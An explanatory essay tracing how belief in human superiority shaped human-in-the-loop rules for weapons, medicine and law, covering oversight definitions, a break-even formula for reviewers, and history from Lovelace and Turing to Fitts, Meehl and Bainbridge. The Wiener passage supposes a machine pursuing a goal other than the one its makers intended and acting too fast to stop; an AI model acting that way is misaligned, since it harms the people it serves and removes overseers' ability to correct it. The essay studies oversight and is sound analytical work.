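# How belief in human superiority shaped human-in-the-loop requirements in weapons, medicine and law

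## What human-in-the-loop requirements demand and the reasons given for them

A human-in-the-loop requirement is a law, directive or standard under which a person must be able to approve, supervise or stop an automated system. Such rules apply to weapons that can select their own targets, software that reads medical scans, and programs that decide who gets a loan or a welfare benefit. In the United States, more than forty government policies call for human oversight of algorithms or human involvement in their decisions, according to *Humans in the Loop*, a survey of the law by the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023).

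The simplest defence of these rules is that a person will catch the machine's mistakes. That defence works only if the person judges better than the machine in at least some cases, and it weakens as machines improve. Other defences, such as the need for someone to answer for the decision, depend much less on human skill.

### In, on and out of the loop

The phrase "human in the loop" comes from engineering, where it meant a person who could halt the system. With a person in the loop, a system cannot act until that person approves the action. A person on the loop watches while the system acts by itself, and can stop it. With everyone out of the loop, the system acts without anyone approving or watching. People use these terms loosely. Crootof and colleagues count anyone who can intervene in a single decision as in the loop, including supervisors whom others would describe as on it. Kobi Leins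 and Anja Kaspersen, in the Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* (2021), object to "on the loop" altogether. They believe policymakers adopted the term to move people further away from the systems.

These labels can cover very different degrees of human involvement. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a car's route planner. In trivial monitoring, the driver enters a destination, the program displays one route, and the driver takes it or ignores it. In an endpoint action, the program offers several routes, perhaps the fastest and the most fuel-efficient, and the driver picks one. In an involved interaction, the driver types that she wants to visit her sibling, then answers the program's questions about when she is travelling, what she needs to bring and who is coming along, with each answer shaping the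 next question. The program may then suggest a route, taking the train, or waiting until nearer the sibling's birthday.

In all these versions the driver is in the loop, because the car doesn't move until she decides. If the program chooses the route and steers a self-driving car while she sits within reach of a stop button, she is on the loop, whether she follows every turn or hardly looks up. If the vehicle is an empty delivery van that nobody monitors, people are out of the loop once someone has entered the address.

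Chiodo and colleagues define their categories using computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what machines can calculate. They model the program as an algorithm that can pause and consult an "oracle", an outside source of answers, which here is the person. A pause counts as a "real query" only if different answers lead to different sets of possible results. Pressing stop does not count, because it produces no result. Trivial monitoring contains no real queries. An endpoint action contains exactly one, and the person's answer to it is the output. An involved interaction contains more than one, possibly with no upper limit.

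The number of clicks is therefore a poor guide to a person's influence. Ten questions to a clerk are not real queries if the program doesn't use the answers. A driver who clicks to accept the only route offered is in the loop, but she has no more say over the result than a supervisor on the loop with a stop button. Either that click or the long exchange about the sibling can satisfy a rule that requires only a person "in the loop".

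### Reasons for keeping a person there

Crootof and colleagues list nine purposes that a person in the loop may serve and stress that not all of them aim at accuracy. A regulator may want a person present even if that makes the system perform worse. Five reasons recur in the debates over weapons, medicine and law: better judgment, accountability, the dignity of the person affected, a right to contest the decision, and the ability to stop a system whose aims or failures nobody fully understands.

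Better judgment is the reason that depends most on human competence. Michigan's unemployment agency used a program called MIDAS to flag people for fraud, charge them and begin to garnish their wages, all without human involvement. An audit later found that 93% of these findings were wrong, compared with 44% where a person had reviewed the case. The two groups of cases may have differed, so the gap is not an exact measure of the reviewers' skill, but it explains why Michigan agreed to involve a person in every fraud determination.

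A reviewer can also help without being the better judge overall. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a program that estimates a treatment's risk assuming that blood transfusions are available. A physician who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness and refuses transfusions should depart from the estimate, even if the physician is generally poor at estimating risks. Similarly, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that child-welfare call workers overrode risk scores more often when the software had miscalculated them, apparently because the workers had other information about the family.

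Accountability is a different reason for requiring a human in the loop. Pilots of the US Navy's F/A-18 keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer sets the aircraft's angle more reliably than they do, and manual corrections make a crash more likely. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, quotes the flight manual's instruction that "the pilot should attempt to remain out of the loop" while monitoring the launch closely. The pilot is still responsible, and that responsibility does not depend on flying better than the computer.

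Holding a person responsible for a decision is fair only if they had the power, information and time to make it. A person who lacks these becomes what the researcher M. C. Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame when the system fails and so protecting the technology and the company behind it. Chiodo and colleagues note that a single approval at the end makes it easy to tell who decided, but the person approving may have little idea how the machine reached its output. A long exchange between person and machine gives more insight into the process but makes it harder to trace a failure to either of them.

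The argument from dignity is that an automated decision on a serious matter treats a person as an object, a bundle of data. In its strong form, the argument is that a human judge shows respect that a machine cannot, even if the judge makes more errors. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky has called this view "neo-Luddite". A weaker form is that the person in the loop protects dignity by doing something useful, such as listening to individual circumstances, which depends on that person doing it well.

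The right to contest a decision depends partly on the human reviewer's judgment. Someone who loses a job or a parole hearing wants to know the reasons and answer them, but many algorithms cannot produce reasons that a person could dispute. The reviewer does not have to outperform the machine across all cases, because an objection may include facts that were not available to the machine. But the reviewer must be able to tell a good objection from a bad one, or the hearing will offer no remedy.

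Arguments for letting humans stop a system often begin with Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet air defence officer who in 1983 received warnings of a nuclear attack and judged them to be a malfunction. Leins and Kaspersen attribute his decision to an understanding of what the machine's analysis could not establish. Chiodo and colleagues point out that a person must be as capable as the machine at the task to correct its output, but needs only to recognise that something is wrong to stop it, just as a passenger who cannot fly can tell that the plane is diving. This argument for a human power to stop the system can hold even when a machine beats every human on every test, because the tests may not cover the conditions in which it fails or reveal what it is optimising for.

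Recognising a failure still takes attention and time. In 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a pedestrian in Arizona. A driver sat at the wheel to take over if the system failed. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes, the driver was looking down, and the first warning came 0.2 seconds before impact.

Legislators also have reasons for requiring a person that do not depend on that person's competence. They want to slow down a fast system, preserve a job, or show that the authorities have done something.

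### Why the maker's skill does not settle the matter

The claim that people judge better than machines can refer to a machine's designers or to its operators. The designer-superiority assumption is that a machine cannot perform better than the people who made it. The operator-superiority assumption is that the person supervising a system will judge its cases better than it does. A human-in-the-loop requirement aimed at accuracy relies on operator superiority, because the operator is the one who can override the system by replacing or blocking its output.

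Designer superiority does not establish operator superiority. Suppose a diagnostic program is right in 90% of cases and the specialists who built it would be right in 95%. The doctor who supervises it on the ward may still be right in only 80%. To infer operator superiority from designer superiority, one would also have to assume that operators judge as well as designers do, with comparable information and time.

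*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as work that organisations spread over several roles. An operator monitors individual outputs, a domain expert reviews borderline cases, and developers study the system's behaviour over time. The same person rarely fills all these roles, so the developers may understand the system best but never see the case in front of the operator.

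The collision of the destroyer USS John McCain in 2017, which killed ten sailors, shows how wide the gap can be. The captain had put an error-prone new navigation system into manual mode without knowing that this removed safeguards and allowed helmsmen to transfer steering control by accident. The screen showed which station was steering, but in type so small that neither helmsman realised the wrong one had control. The Navy charged the captain with homicide. Crootof and colleagues note that nobody responsible for developing or deploying the system faced known consequences.

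An operator can be superior to a machine even when its designers are not. A program may read scans better than the engineers who wrote it, and a nurse may still know that the scan belongs to a different patient. But a general belief that operators are superior is hard to reconcile with the reasons for buying such systems. Sterz, Baum, Biewer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, observe that developers build many AI systems to improve on the decisions of human experts, and that those same experts then oversee them.

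### The break-even condition

People often expect a person and a machine together to do better than either alone. The idea has roots in the psychologist Paul Fitts's 1951 list of what each does best. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) counts that expectation among the flawed assumptions about oversight.

Let e be the machine's error rate, d the share of its errors that the person corrects, and f the share of its correct outputs that the person wrongly overturns. The person removes errors at a rate of e·d and adds new ones at a rate of (1 − e)·f. Oversight therefore lowers the error rate by

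e·d − (1 − e)·f.

The two terms are equal when e = f / (d + f), which is the break-even error rate. The reviewer helps if the machine's error rate is above this value and does harm if it is below. A reviewer who corrects half of the machine's errors (d = 0.5) and overturns one correct output in twenty (f = 0.05) breaks even at an error rate of about 9.1%.

| Machine's error rate | Errors per 1,000 cases | Errors corrected | New errors introduced | Final error rate |
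|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 100 | 40 | 14% |
| 9.1% | 91 | about 45 | about 45 | 9.1% |
| 2% | 20 | 10 | 49 | 5.9% |

The same person, working in the same way, reduces the weak machine's errors but nearly triples the strong one's, because a good machine makes few errors to correct and the reviewer can wrongly overturn its many correct outputs. If a machine has a 2% error rate, a reviewer who catches half the errors will still add more than they remove if they wrongly overturn more than about 1% of the correct outputs.

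A doctor who is right 80% of the time may be asked to review the diagnoses of a program that is right 90% of the time. If the diagnosis is yes or no and she substitutes her own answer whenever she disagrees, the final answer is always hers, and the error rate doubles from 10% to 20%. She can improve on the program only by overriding it selectively, when she has grounds to think it is wrong.

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) uses signal detection theory to analyse a reviewer's ability to detect errors. The theory separates sensitivity, which is how well someone tells errors from correct outputs, from response bias, which is how readily they report an error on given evidence. A reviewer who only becomes more suspicious catches a larger share of errors (d) but also wrongly flags a larger share of correct outputs (f). Raising d without raising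 f requires greater sensitivity.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when it is wrong, works in the opposite direction. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 teachers were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grading error if they believed that an AI had made it. In the extreme case, a reviewer accepts every output, so d and f are both zero and the reviewer does neither harm nor good. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) quotes a clause of the EU's AI Act that requires overseers of high-risk systems to remain aware of this tendency, but overseers cannot know from awareness alone which outputs to doubt.

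Measured rates can be much worse than those in the table. Participants in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) adopted 77% of a model's correct suggestions and 61% of its incorrect ones on questions where the model had low confidence. So f was 23%, and d was at most 39%, since rejecting a wrong answer does not guarantee finding the right one. At those rates, people would break even only if the machine erred in at least 37% of cases. But these questions were hard, and the same people might do better on others.

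The formula's main limit is that d and f change with the system rather than being fixed traits of a person. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites evidence that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of errors when errors are rare, so d may fall as the machine improves. Motivation can fall too. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that if reviewers' pay depends only on the accuracy of the final output, the cost of keeping them attentive grows without limit as the AI approaches perfection. Its model leaves out wrongful overrides, so reviewers in it can never do harm, and adding f makes the outlook for oversight worse.

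A reviewer's d also depends on workload and management. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used a program to sort job seekers into categories of support. Advisers had the authority to override it, but according to the EDPS they had too much work and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. Under those conditions, even a capable reviewer has a low d.

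The formula also treats every error as equally bad, which is seldom true. Suppose a program that screens head scans for bleeding errs only by missing bleeds, and a wrongful override leads only to an unnecessary second look. In the last row of the table, the reviewer corrects 10 errors and introduces 49. Her review is still worthwhile if a missed bleed is more than 4.9 times as bad as an unnecessary second look, and most patients would put the ratio far higher. Where a wrongful override is the more serious error, as when a doctor withholds a treatment that the program rightly recommended, review can do more harm than good even if it reduces the total number of errors.

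## 1843 to 1962: the argument over whether a machine can outdo its maker

The assumption that a machine cannot outdo its designer is older than electronic computers. In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never built. She warned against exaggerating its powers, writing that it had no pretensions to originate anything and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

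Lovelace expected the Engine to outdo people at arithmetic, though later writers took her remark to mean that a machine cannot outdo its maker. Astronomers had published about 295 coefficients describing irregularities in the Moon's motion, and their calculations agreed exactly on only 101. She wrote that faulty observations might explain part of the disagreement, but that the Engine would remove the errors of calculation. People also didn't need to work out a formula beforehand, so long as they knew the steps. Her remark was about where the method comes from, and a machine that only follows its maker's method may still carry it out better than the maker does.

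### Turing's reply

In a British dispute over the phrase "electronic brain", the physicist Douglas Hartree objected to the term in a 1946 letter to the Times, according to *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024). He wrote that computers could do only what they were told by "the operators who set them up", and in 1949 he cited Lovelace's remark in support. Hartree used "operators" to mean the people who programmed the machine, so his statement covers both designers and operators.

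The mathematician Alan Turing answered in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) that Hartree had left open whether someone could build a machine that learns. Turing argued that if any digital machine could learn, the Analytical Engine could have learned too, because with enough storage and speed it could imitate any other digital machine.

Turing then addressed the claim that a machine can never surprise us. He wrote that machines often surprised him, usually because he had worked out what to expect in a hurried, slipshod way. He blamed the claim on the false assumption that anyone who knows a fact sees all its consequences at once. His reply is fairly weak, since a programmer's surprise may show only carelessness. Turing did not expect it to silence his critics.

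Turing's stronger reply to Lovelace concerned learning. He proposed writing a simple program, comparable to a child's mind, and educating it, partly through rewards and punishments. Its teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though able to predict some of its behaviour. In ordinary computing, by contrast, the programmer aims for a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. Turing thought Lovelace's remark looked strange once people could build a machine without that picture. He had tried teaching one such machine himself but did not consider the experiment a real success.

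### Ashby's chess machine

Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (1950) granted that a machine might defeat its designer, who could then weaken its play. In a 1952 article, *Can a Mechanical Chess-player Outplay its Designer?*, the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby asked whether a machine could find a better strategy than the one its designer gave it. He set aside victories by brute calculation, in which a machine beats its designer by applying the designer's own method to more positions.

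Ashby was answering the old principle that a product cannot contain more design than its maker put in. This principle, familiar from the argument that the order in nature proves the existence of God, seemed to rule out a machine that could outdo its maker.

1. If the designer writes down all the good moves, the machine can be no better than the designer. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Intelligence Amplification* gives this as the case in which the principle holds.
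2. The designer can instead connect the machine to a random source, which produces ways of playing that nobody chose.
3. The machine tries these out, keeps those that lead to wins and discards the rest.
4. The strategy that survives reflects the results of the games, and the designer never had that information.

The introduction to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a chapter of Ashby's collected papers, concludes that a machine that outdoes its maker has two designers, the person who built it and the environment that sends it information. The builder still has to decide what counts as success.

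In a 1956 sequel, reprinted in the same chapter, Ashby compared the objection to a medieval engineer's belief that no machine could give out more work than a man put in. A stoker can keep a whole factory running because the little work of shoveling coal releases the much larger energy in it. Ashby thought choices could be amplified in the same way. Someone who picks one of two plumbers to call makes a one-bit choice, and a secretary who then finds that plumber's number among 50,000 in the directory makes a 15.6-bit choice. Ashby had also built a device, the Homeostat, that searched about 300,000 random settings until it found one that kept four needles stable, and he had not foreseen which settings would work.

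Ashby proved that if his machine settles down, it settles on a solution, but he did not show how long that would take. He estimated that a machine checking a million chess positions a second would need nearly a billion billion years to look two moves ahead for each side, with ten pieces a side and six moves per piece. That figure is wrong because he let all ten pieces move at once. A chess player moves one piece per turn, which gives about 60 options at each of four steps, or 13 million sequences, and the same machine would finish in 13 seconds. Longer searches do become impossible, but Ashby answered that many real problems split into parts. A problem with a thousand components, each with a hundred settings, has 100¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations. If each component can be set separately, 100,000 trials are enough, which would take a little over a day at one per second.

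Ashby doubted that chess was a fair test, since moving a rook by one square can completely change the value of a position. He had shown that a machine could in principle outdo its designer, but he had no machine that played chess well.

### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) that after 8 or 10 hours of machine play, a computer could learn to play checkers better than the person who wrote its program.

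The program looked ahead, usually at least three moves and further when captures were pending. It then scored each position it reached with an evaluation function, a weighted sum of features of the board:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

Each x measures a feature a player might care about, such as an advantage in pieces or in freedom to move, and each w is the weight given to that feature. The program worked backwards from these scores, assuming that the opponent would always choose the reply that was worst for the machine. Suppose one move leads to a score of +20 or −7, depending on the reply, and another leads to +4 or +3. The program values the first move at −7 and the second at +3, so it plays the second.

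The program learned in two ways, one of which was to store positions from earlier games with the scores it had calculated for them by looking ahead. If a three-move search ended at a stored position whose score already came from a three-move search, the program was in effect looking six moves ahead.

The program's other way of learning was to adjust its weights while playing against a copy of itself whose weights stayed fixed. At each turn it compared a position's immediate score with the score it got by looking ahead. If the second was higher, the program had undervalued the position, so it gave more weight to the features that favoured it. If the learning version won, the copy received its weights. Samuel supplied a list of features that might matter, but the program had to calculate how much each one mattered and even whether it was good or bad. Samuel also refused to give the program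 standard openings or other human knowledge of good play.

The result disproved the assumption that a machine cannot outdo its designer, but only for one game and one designer. It did not show that the machine played better than experts. Samuel wrote in his 1967 follow-up, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, that a much improved version still could not outplay checkers masters. The case is mixed by Ashby's stricter standard, because part of the program's strength was calculation and Samuel had chosen the features, but the program learned the weights through play.

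Samuel's program could become better at checkers than he was, but it could not correct the goal he had set. He fixed the sign of the term that made having more pieces count as good, and described it as one of the instructions defining the machine's task. With the sign reversed, the program would play "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces, and learning would only make it better at losing them.

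### The exchange between Wiener and Samuel

Norbert Wiener, an MIT mathematician, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he used the checkers program as evidence for his warning that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". He was arguing against the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. Many people, he wrote, concluded from this belief that a machine must always remain subject to its makers and open to human interference.

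Wiener's argument about speed does not require the machine to be more intelligent than anyone. A driver who sees a wall may hit it before he can brake. The owner of a bottle factory that runs for maximum output may go bankrupt before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener compared the person in charge to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls because the brain does not receive information about the body's position. Even an operator with excellent judgment and a working stop button may therefore not know when to press it.

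Wiener also argued that a machine might pursue the wrong purpose. He imagined one learning from war games when to launch a nuclear attack. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might win on points even if the country did not survive. Similarly, in W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Wiener advised that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure they have given it "the purpose which we really desire".

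Samuel replied in Science that September. A machine "is not a genie" and has no will, he wrote in a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*. He argued that its apparent intentions are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones it derives from them by the programmer's rules. Unless it malfunctions, he wrote, it puts out nothing that has not been put in.

Samuel had published evidence that a machine can play better than its maker, so he can hardly have meant to deny it. He and Wiener disagreed largely about purpose, and their views on that were closer than they sound. Wiener's bottle factory could ruin its owner without a will of its own, by doing what the owner asked. Samuel's give-away checkers is a harmless version of the same problem. Samuel had a better case against Wiener's comparison of machines with clever slaves who come to dominate their masters,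 because getting better at checkers does not give a program a wish to disobey. But his reply does not answer Wiener's argument about speed, since a machine without a will can still act too fast for anyone to stop it.

Neither man changed his position. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man" and said that some problems should in justice be delegated to machines. Around 1981, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, he still wrote of Wiener's "obsession with the dangers of automation". Lovelace's view also persisted in the press, where Burck (1964), in *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, told Fortune readers that a computer's conclusions are the logical consequences of its data and program.

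No known record shows that the people who drafted later human-in-the-loop requirements relied on Lovelace, Turing, Ashby, Samuel or Wiener. Wiener's article is good evidence that many people in 1960 thought humans were guaranteed control over a machine because humans had made it. Finding out whether legislators later acted on that belief would require examining the history of each rule.

### People and computers in chess

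Chess settled the question of skill when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (Ensmenger, 2011) describes how deep searching, which used the same backward reasoning as Samuel's program, came to dominate computer chess. In Ashby's terms, this was closer to beating people by calculation than to outplaying them. AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind announced in 2017, comes much nearer to what Ashby had in mind. It started with only the rules, learned by playing against itself, and defeated Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time.

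Between those two events, a more hopeful claim became popular: a person with a computer beats a computer alone. It revived the expectation behind Fitts's list that people and machines would make up for each other's weaknesses. In a 2005 "freestyle" chess tournament, which allowed any combination of people and computers, two American amateurs using three ordinary computers finished ahead of grandmasters who also had computer help. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good way of working with it was better than a strong computer alone. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, cited the 2005 result in 2015 to explain why the Pentagon wanted to combine people with machines. His argument was about military performance, and he did not propose a new human-in-the-loop requirement.

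The advantage of human-computer teams over computers alone seems to have lasted into the 2010s. At a 2014 freestyle event, according to the writer Kevin Kelly in Wired, teams of people and computers won 53 games and computers playing alone won 42. Those totals are a rough guide, since entrants could differ in hardware and software as well as in human help. No similar contest shows when the advantage ended, and the best later evidence is indirect. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may consult computers for days over a move, nearly every game now ends in a draw, which suggests that the human partner seldom adds enough to win. The advantage probably faded in the later 2010s.

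The break-even condition predicts this decline for a machine that keeps improving, and *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) describes a steady rise in the ratings of chess programs as computers became faster. Chess is also an unusually hard test for the human partner, who has no private information to add because the rules fix the goal and both partners can see the whole board.

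## 1951 to 1983: dividing tasks between people and machines

Engineers who automated aircraft and factories had to decide which tasks to give to people and which to machines. They call this function allocation, and their best-known guide to it came from a study of air traffic control.

### Fitts's list

In 1950 the US Air Navigation Development Board, which was planning a new air traffic control system, paid for a study of the people who would work in it. Ten psychologists wrote the report, and Paul Fitts of Ohio State University edited it. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Henneman, Frick and colleagues, 1951) described four ways to divide the work between people and machines. Machines could do everything, or do everything while a person monitored them. A person could perform only the critical tasks. Or people could stay in control, while machines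 gathered and displayed the information they needed.

To help planners choose, the psychologists listed what each side did better.

| People appear to surpass present-day machines in | Present-day machines appear to surpass people in |
|---|---|
| detecting faint light or sound | responding quickly and applying force smoothly |
| perceiving patterns | repetitive, routine tasks |
| improvising and using flexible procedures | storing information briefly, then erasing it |
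| storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | deductive reasoning, including computation |
| "Ability to reason inductively" | doing many things at once |
| "Ability to exercise judgment" | |

The psychologists used "inductive reasoning" to mean forming a new principle from many observations, as Einstein did with the idea behind his theory. They called judgment "nebulous" and traced it largely to memory. An experienced controller who meets an emergency not exactly like any before it can still draw on similar cases, including some he has only heard about.

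The list makes explicit the assumption that human operators are superior, but only in certain abilities and only compared with the machines of 1951. The psychologists wrote that they could not foresee what later machines might do, and that some of their statements were little better than informed opinion. They came close to the popular reading of Lovelace when they wrote about flexibility, saying that a machine would try only as many kinds of solution "as its designer planned for". Ashby published his argument against that idea the following year.

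The psychologists advised that "in general machines should monitor humans", rather than the reverse. Equipment could, for example, prevent a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. The psychologists thought people made poor monitors, because someone with little to do becomes bored and inattentive and may fall asleep. A controller also cannot take over sensibly in an emergency without knowing what the traffic was doing just before it. Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee that submitted the report, warned in the foreword that readers might dispute this advice.

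### How the list became a method

Engineers turned the list into a procedure. They divided a system into tasks, worked out which abilities each task needed, and assigned each one to people or machines, whichever had the advantage. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) states the rule literally as automating what machines do better and leaving the rest to people. Fitts himself came to regret the list, and in 1962 he called his attempt at one "trivial and somewhat misleading". By 1970 the approach had a nickname, MABA-MABA, short for "men are better at, machines are better at". A 1997 review found it was still the most widely used method of function allocation, and legal scholars have since taken it up in debates about algorithms.

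Under this method, people keep a task only while they do it better than machines, so they lose it once machines overtake them. Nehemiah Jordan, a critic of the list, argued in 1963 that machines can replace people to the extent that the two are comparable. Fitts had similarly written the year before that once psychologists understand how a person performs a task, engineers should be able to build a machine that does it as well or better.

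De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a good approximation but accept that machines have caught up with people on some of its items. By 2011 machine learning had given computers a form of inductive reasoning, and evidence about judgment had appeared much earlier.

### Judgment against a formula

*Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, published by the psychologist Paul Meehl in 1954, compared two ways of predicting what will happen to someone, such as whether a prisoner will break parole. In clinical prediction, a professional weighs the facts mentally, while in statistical prediction, a fixed formula or table combines them, often with arithmetic simple enough to do on paper.

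Meehl found about 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with a formula's. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the formula did at least as well in every one. Meehl had originally counted one study in the clinicians' favor, but a statistical error had inflated its result.

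The earliest study, from 1928, covered 3,000 men paroled from Illinois prisons. The sociologist Burgess took 21 facts about each man, such as his crime and previous offences, and counted the ones that experts considered favourable or unfavourable. Three prison psychiatrists predicted success on parole slightly better than this tally did, but they predicted failure much worse and left many cases undecided.

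In a 1943 study, a formula predicted college students' first-year grades from their school record and one aptitude test. Counselors had those two facts plus other test scores, an eight-page form about the student's life and an interview. For women, the counselors' predictions were about as accurate as the formula's, and for men they were less accurate.

The widest gap came in a 1941 study of electroshock therapy for schizophrenia. Across all 343 patients, a 30-item scale predicted the outcome correctly in about 81% of cases and the psychiatric staff in about 45%. Hospital staff also judged the outcomes, which probably made their colleagues' predictions look more accurate than they were. The scale still depended on clinicians, because many of its items were their own impressions of the patient. In Fitts's terms, people still did the perceiving, but arithmetic replaced their judgment in combining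 those impressions into a prediction.

William Grove and his colleagues later collected 136 studies from medicine, psychology, education, criminal justice and business. Grove and Meehl counted one side as better only if the gap was at least as large as that between 50% and 60% of predictions correct. Formulas predicted better in 64 studies, people did in 8, and the two were roughly tied in the other 64. Grove, Zald and colleagues published the full analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, in 2000. Formulas had an average advantage of about 10% and were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the method of analysis.

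In most of these studies the people had more information than the formula, and they never had less. Their experience made little difference to how well they did against the formula. Grove and Meehl had hoped to find some field in which clinicians did better, but the eight studies in which people did better had nothing obvious in common. A narrower review of mental health practitioners, *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), found only a "somewhat greater accuracy" for statistical methods across 67 studies.

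This is strong evidence against the operator-superiority assumption for decisions that recur often enough to build a formula from past results. It has less bearing on the unprecedented emergencies that Fitts's group had in mind, for which no such record exists. It also leaves open whether a person who sees the formula's answer can improve on it by occasionally overriding it. In Meehl's example, a formula puts the chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight at 90%, but the professor has just broken a leg, so anyone should override it. But people who look for exceptions tend to find too many, and a reviewer who does so will not meet the break-even condition.

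### Ten levels of automation

Fitts's method assigns a whole task to either a person or a machine. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, two MIT engineers studying remotely controlled underwater vehicles, set out ways for people and machines to share a task. Their *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) proposed a scale of ten levels of automation.

At level 1 the person makes all the decisions. At levels 2 to 4 the computer helps more and more with the choice, first by listing options and eventually by selecting one, such as which valve to close when an underwater robot finds a leaking pipe. The person still decides whether to act. From level 5 the computer can carry out its own choice.

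- **Level 5:** The computer closes the valve only if the operator approves.
- **Level 6:** The computer tells the operator what it is about to do, early enough for the operator to stop it. If the operator does nothing, it closes the valve.
- **Level 7:** The computer closes the valve and then tells the operator, who can only deal with the result.

In later vocabulary, the operator is in the loop at level 5, on the loop at level 6 and out of the loop at level 7. If the operator falls asleep, the valve stays open at level 5 and closes at level 6. The safer level depends on whether a wrongly closed valve would do more damage than the leak, not on the operator's skill.

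Above level 7, the operator is also no longer always told what happened. At level 8 the computer reports only if the operator asks, and at level 9 only if it decides the operator should know. At level 10 it decides whether to do the job at all.

Sheridan and Verplank kept people in control of underwater work largely because nobody yet knew how to build a robot that could manage it alone. This reasoning did not depend on operators always judging better than machines. They expected computers to take over some human functions and make others more demanding.

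The scale treats automation as a single quantity, which is too simple for many systems. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000), Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens applied the scale separately to gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A radar system might collect and sort its data with almost no human help but leave the decision to a controller.

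Engineers hoped that the middle levels would keep operators alert and involved. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports a test of this on a simulated control task. Performance was worse when people and the computer generated options together than when either did so alone. But people recovered better when the automation failed if they had been carrying out the actions themselves. An arrangement that prepares operators for a failure may therefore work poorly when the automation is functioning.

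### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, studied people who ran automated industrial plants. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she argued that automation could add to the problems of relying on a human operator instead of removing them.

She wrote that a designer may think operators unreliable and inefficient, and so try to eliminate them from the system. But designers' own mistakes can be a major cause of trouble in running a plant. Operators also still have to do any task that the designer "cannot think how to automate", which leaves them with an arbitrary collection of jobs and little support in doing them.

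Bainbridge's account fits poorly with the view that engineers kept people in the loop because they believed in human superiority. The designers she describes believed nearly the opposite, and kept a person because the machine could not yet do the whole job. She did not survey designers, so her account does not show how common this attitude was. Such designers still partly shared the assumption that operators were superior. They distrusted operators in routine work, which the designers understood well, but relied on them in abnormal conditions, which the designers could not specify in advance.

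Bainbridge then asked whether operators could do the tasks left to them, one of which is taking over when the automation fails. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and makes it swing back and forth. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a beginner again. Yet a plant that needs a manual takeover probably has something wrong with it, so its operator needs more skill than usual.

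Knowledge of the plant fades in a similar way, because people remember what they use. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated systems of her day were "riding on" the skills of people who had once run the plants by hand, and whose successors would never have had that practice. An operator also needs to know what the process has been doing recently. Manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but an operator who has to take over suddenly can't prepare this way.

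The other job left to people is monitoring. Bainbridge cited Norman Mackworth's vigilance experiments, which Fitts's group had also used, as evidence that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. An automatic alarm can do the monitoring instead, but somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. Managers sometimes made operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

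Even an attentive operator could not fully check the computer's decisions. The company installed the computer because it could do the job better than the operator, then asked the operator to check that it was working properly. When a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the operator cannot follow its decisions as it makes them and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." She also asked whose answer should count when the operator and the computer disagreed, if the company had automated the decisions because human judgment was inadequate.

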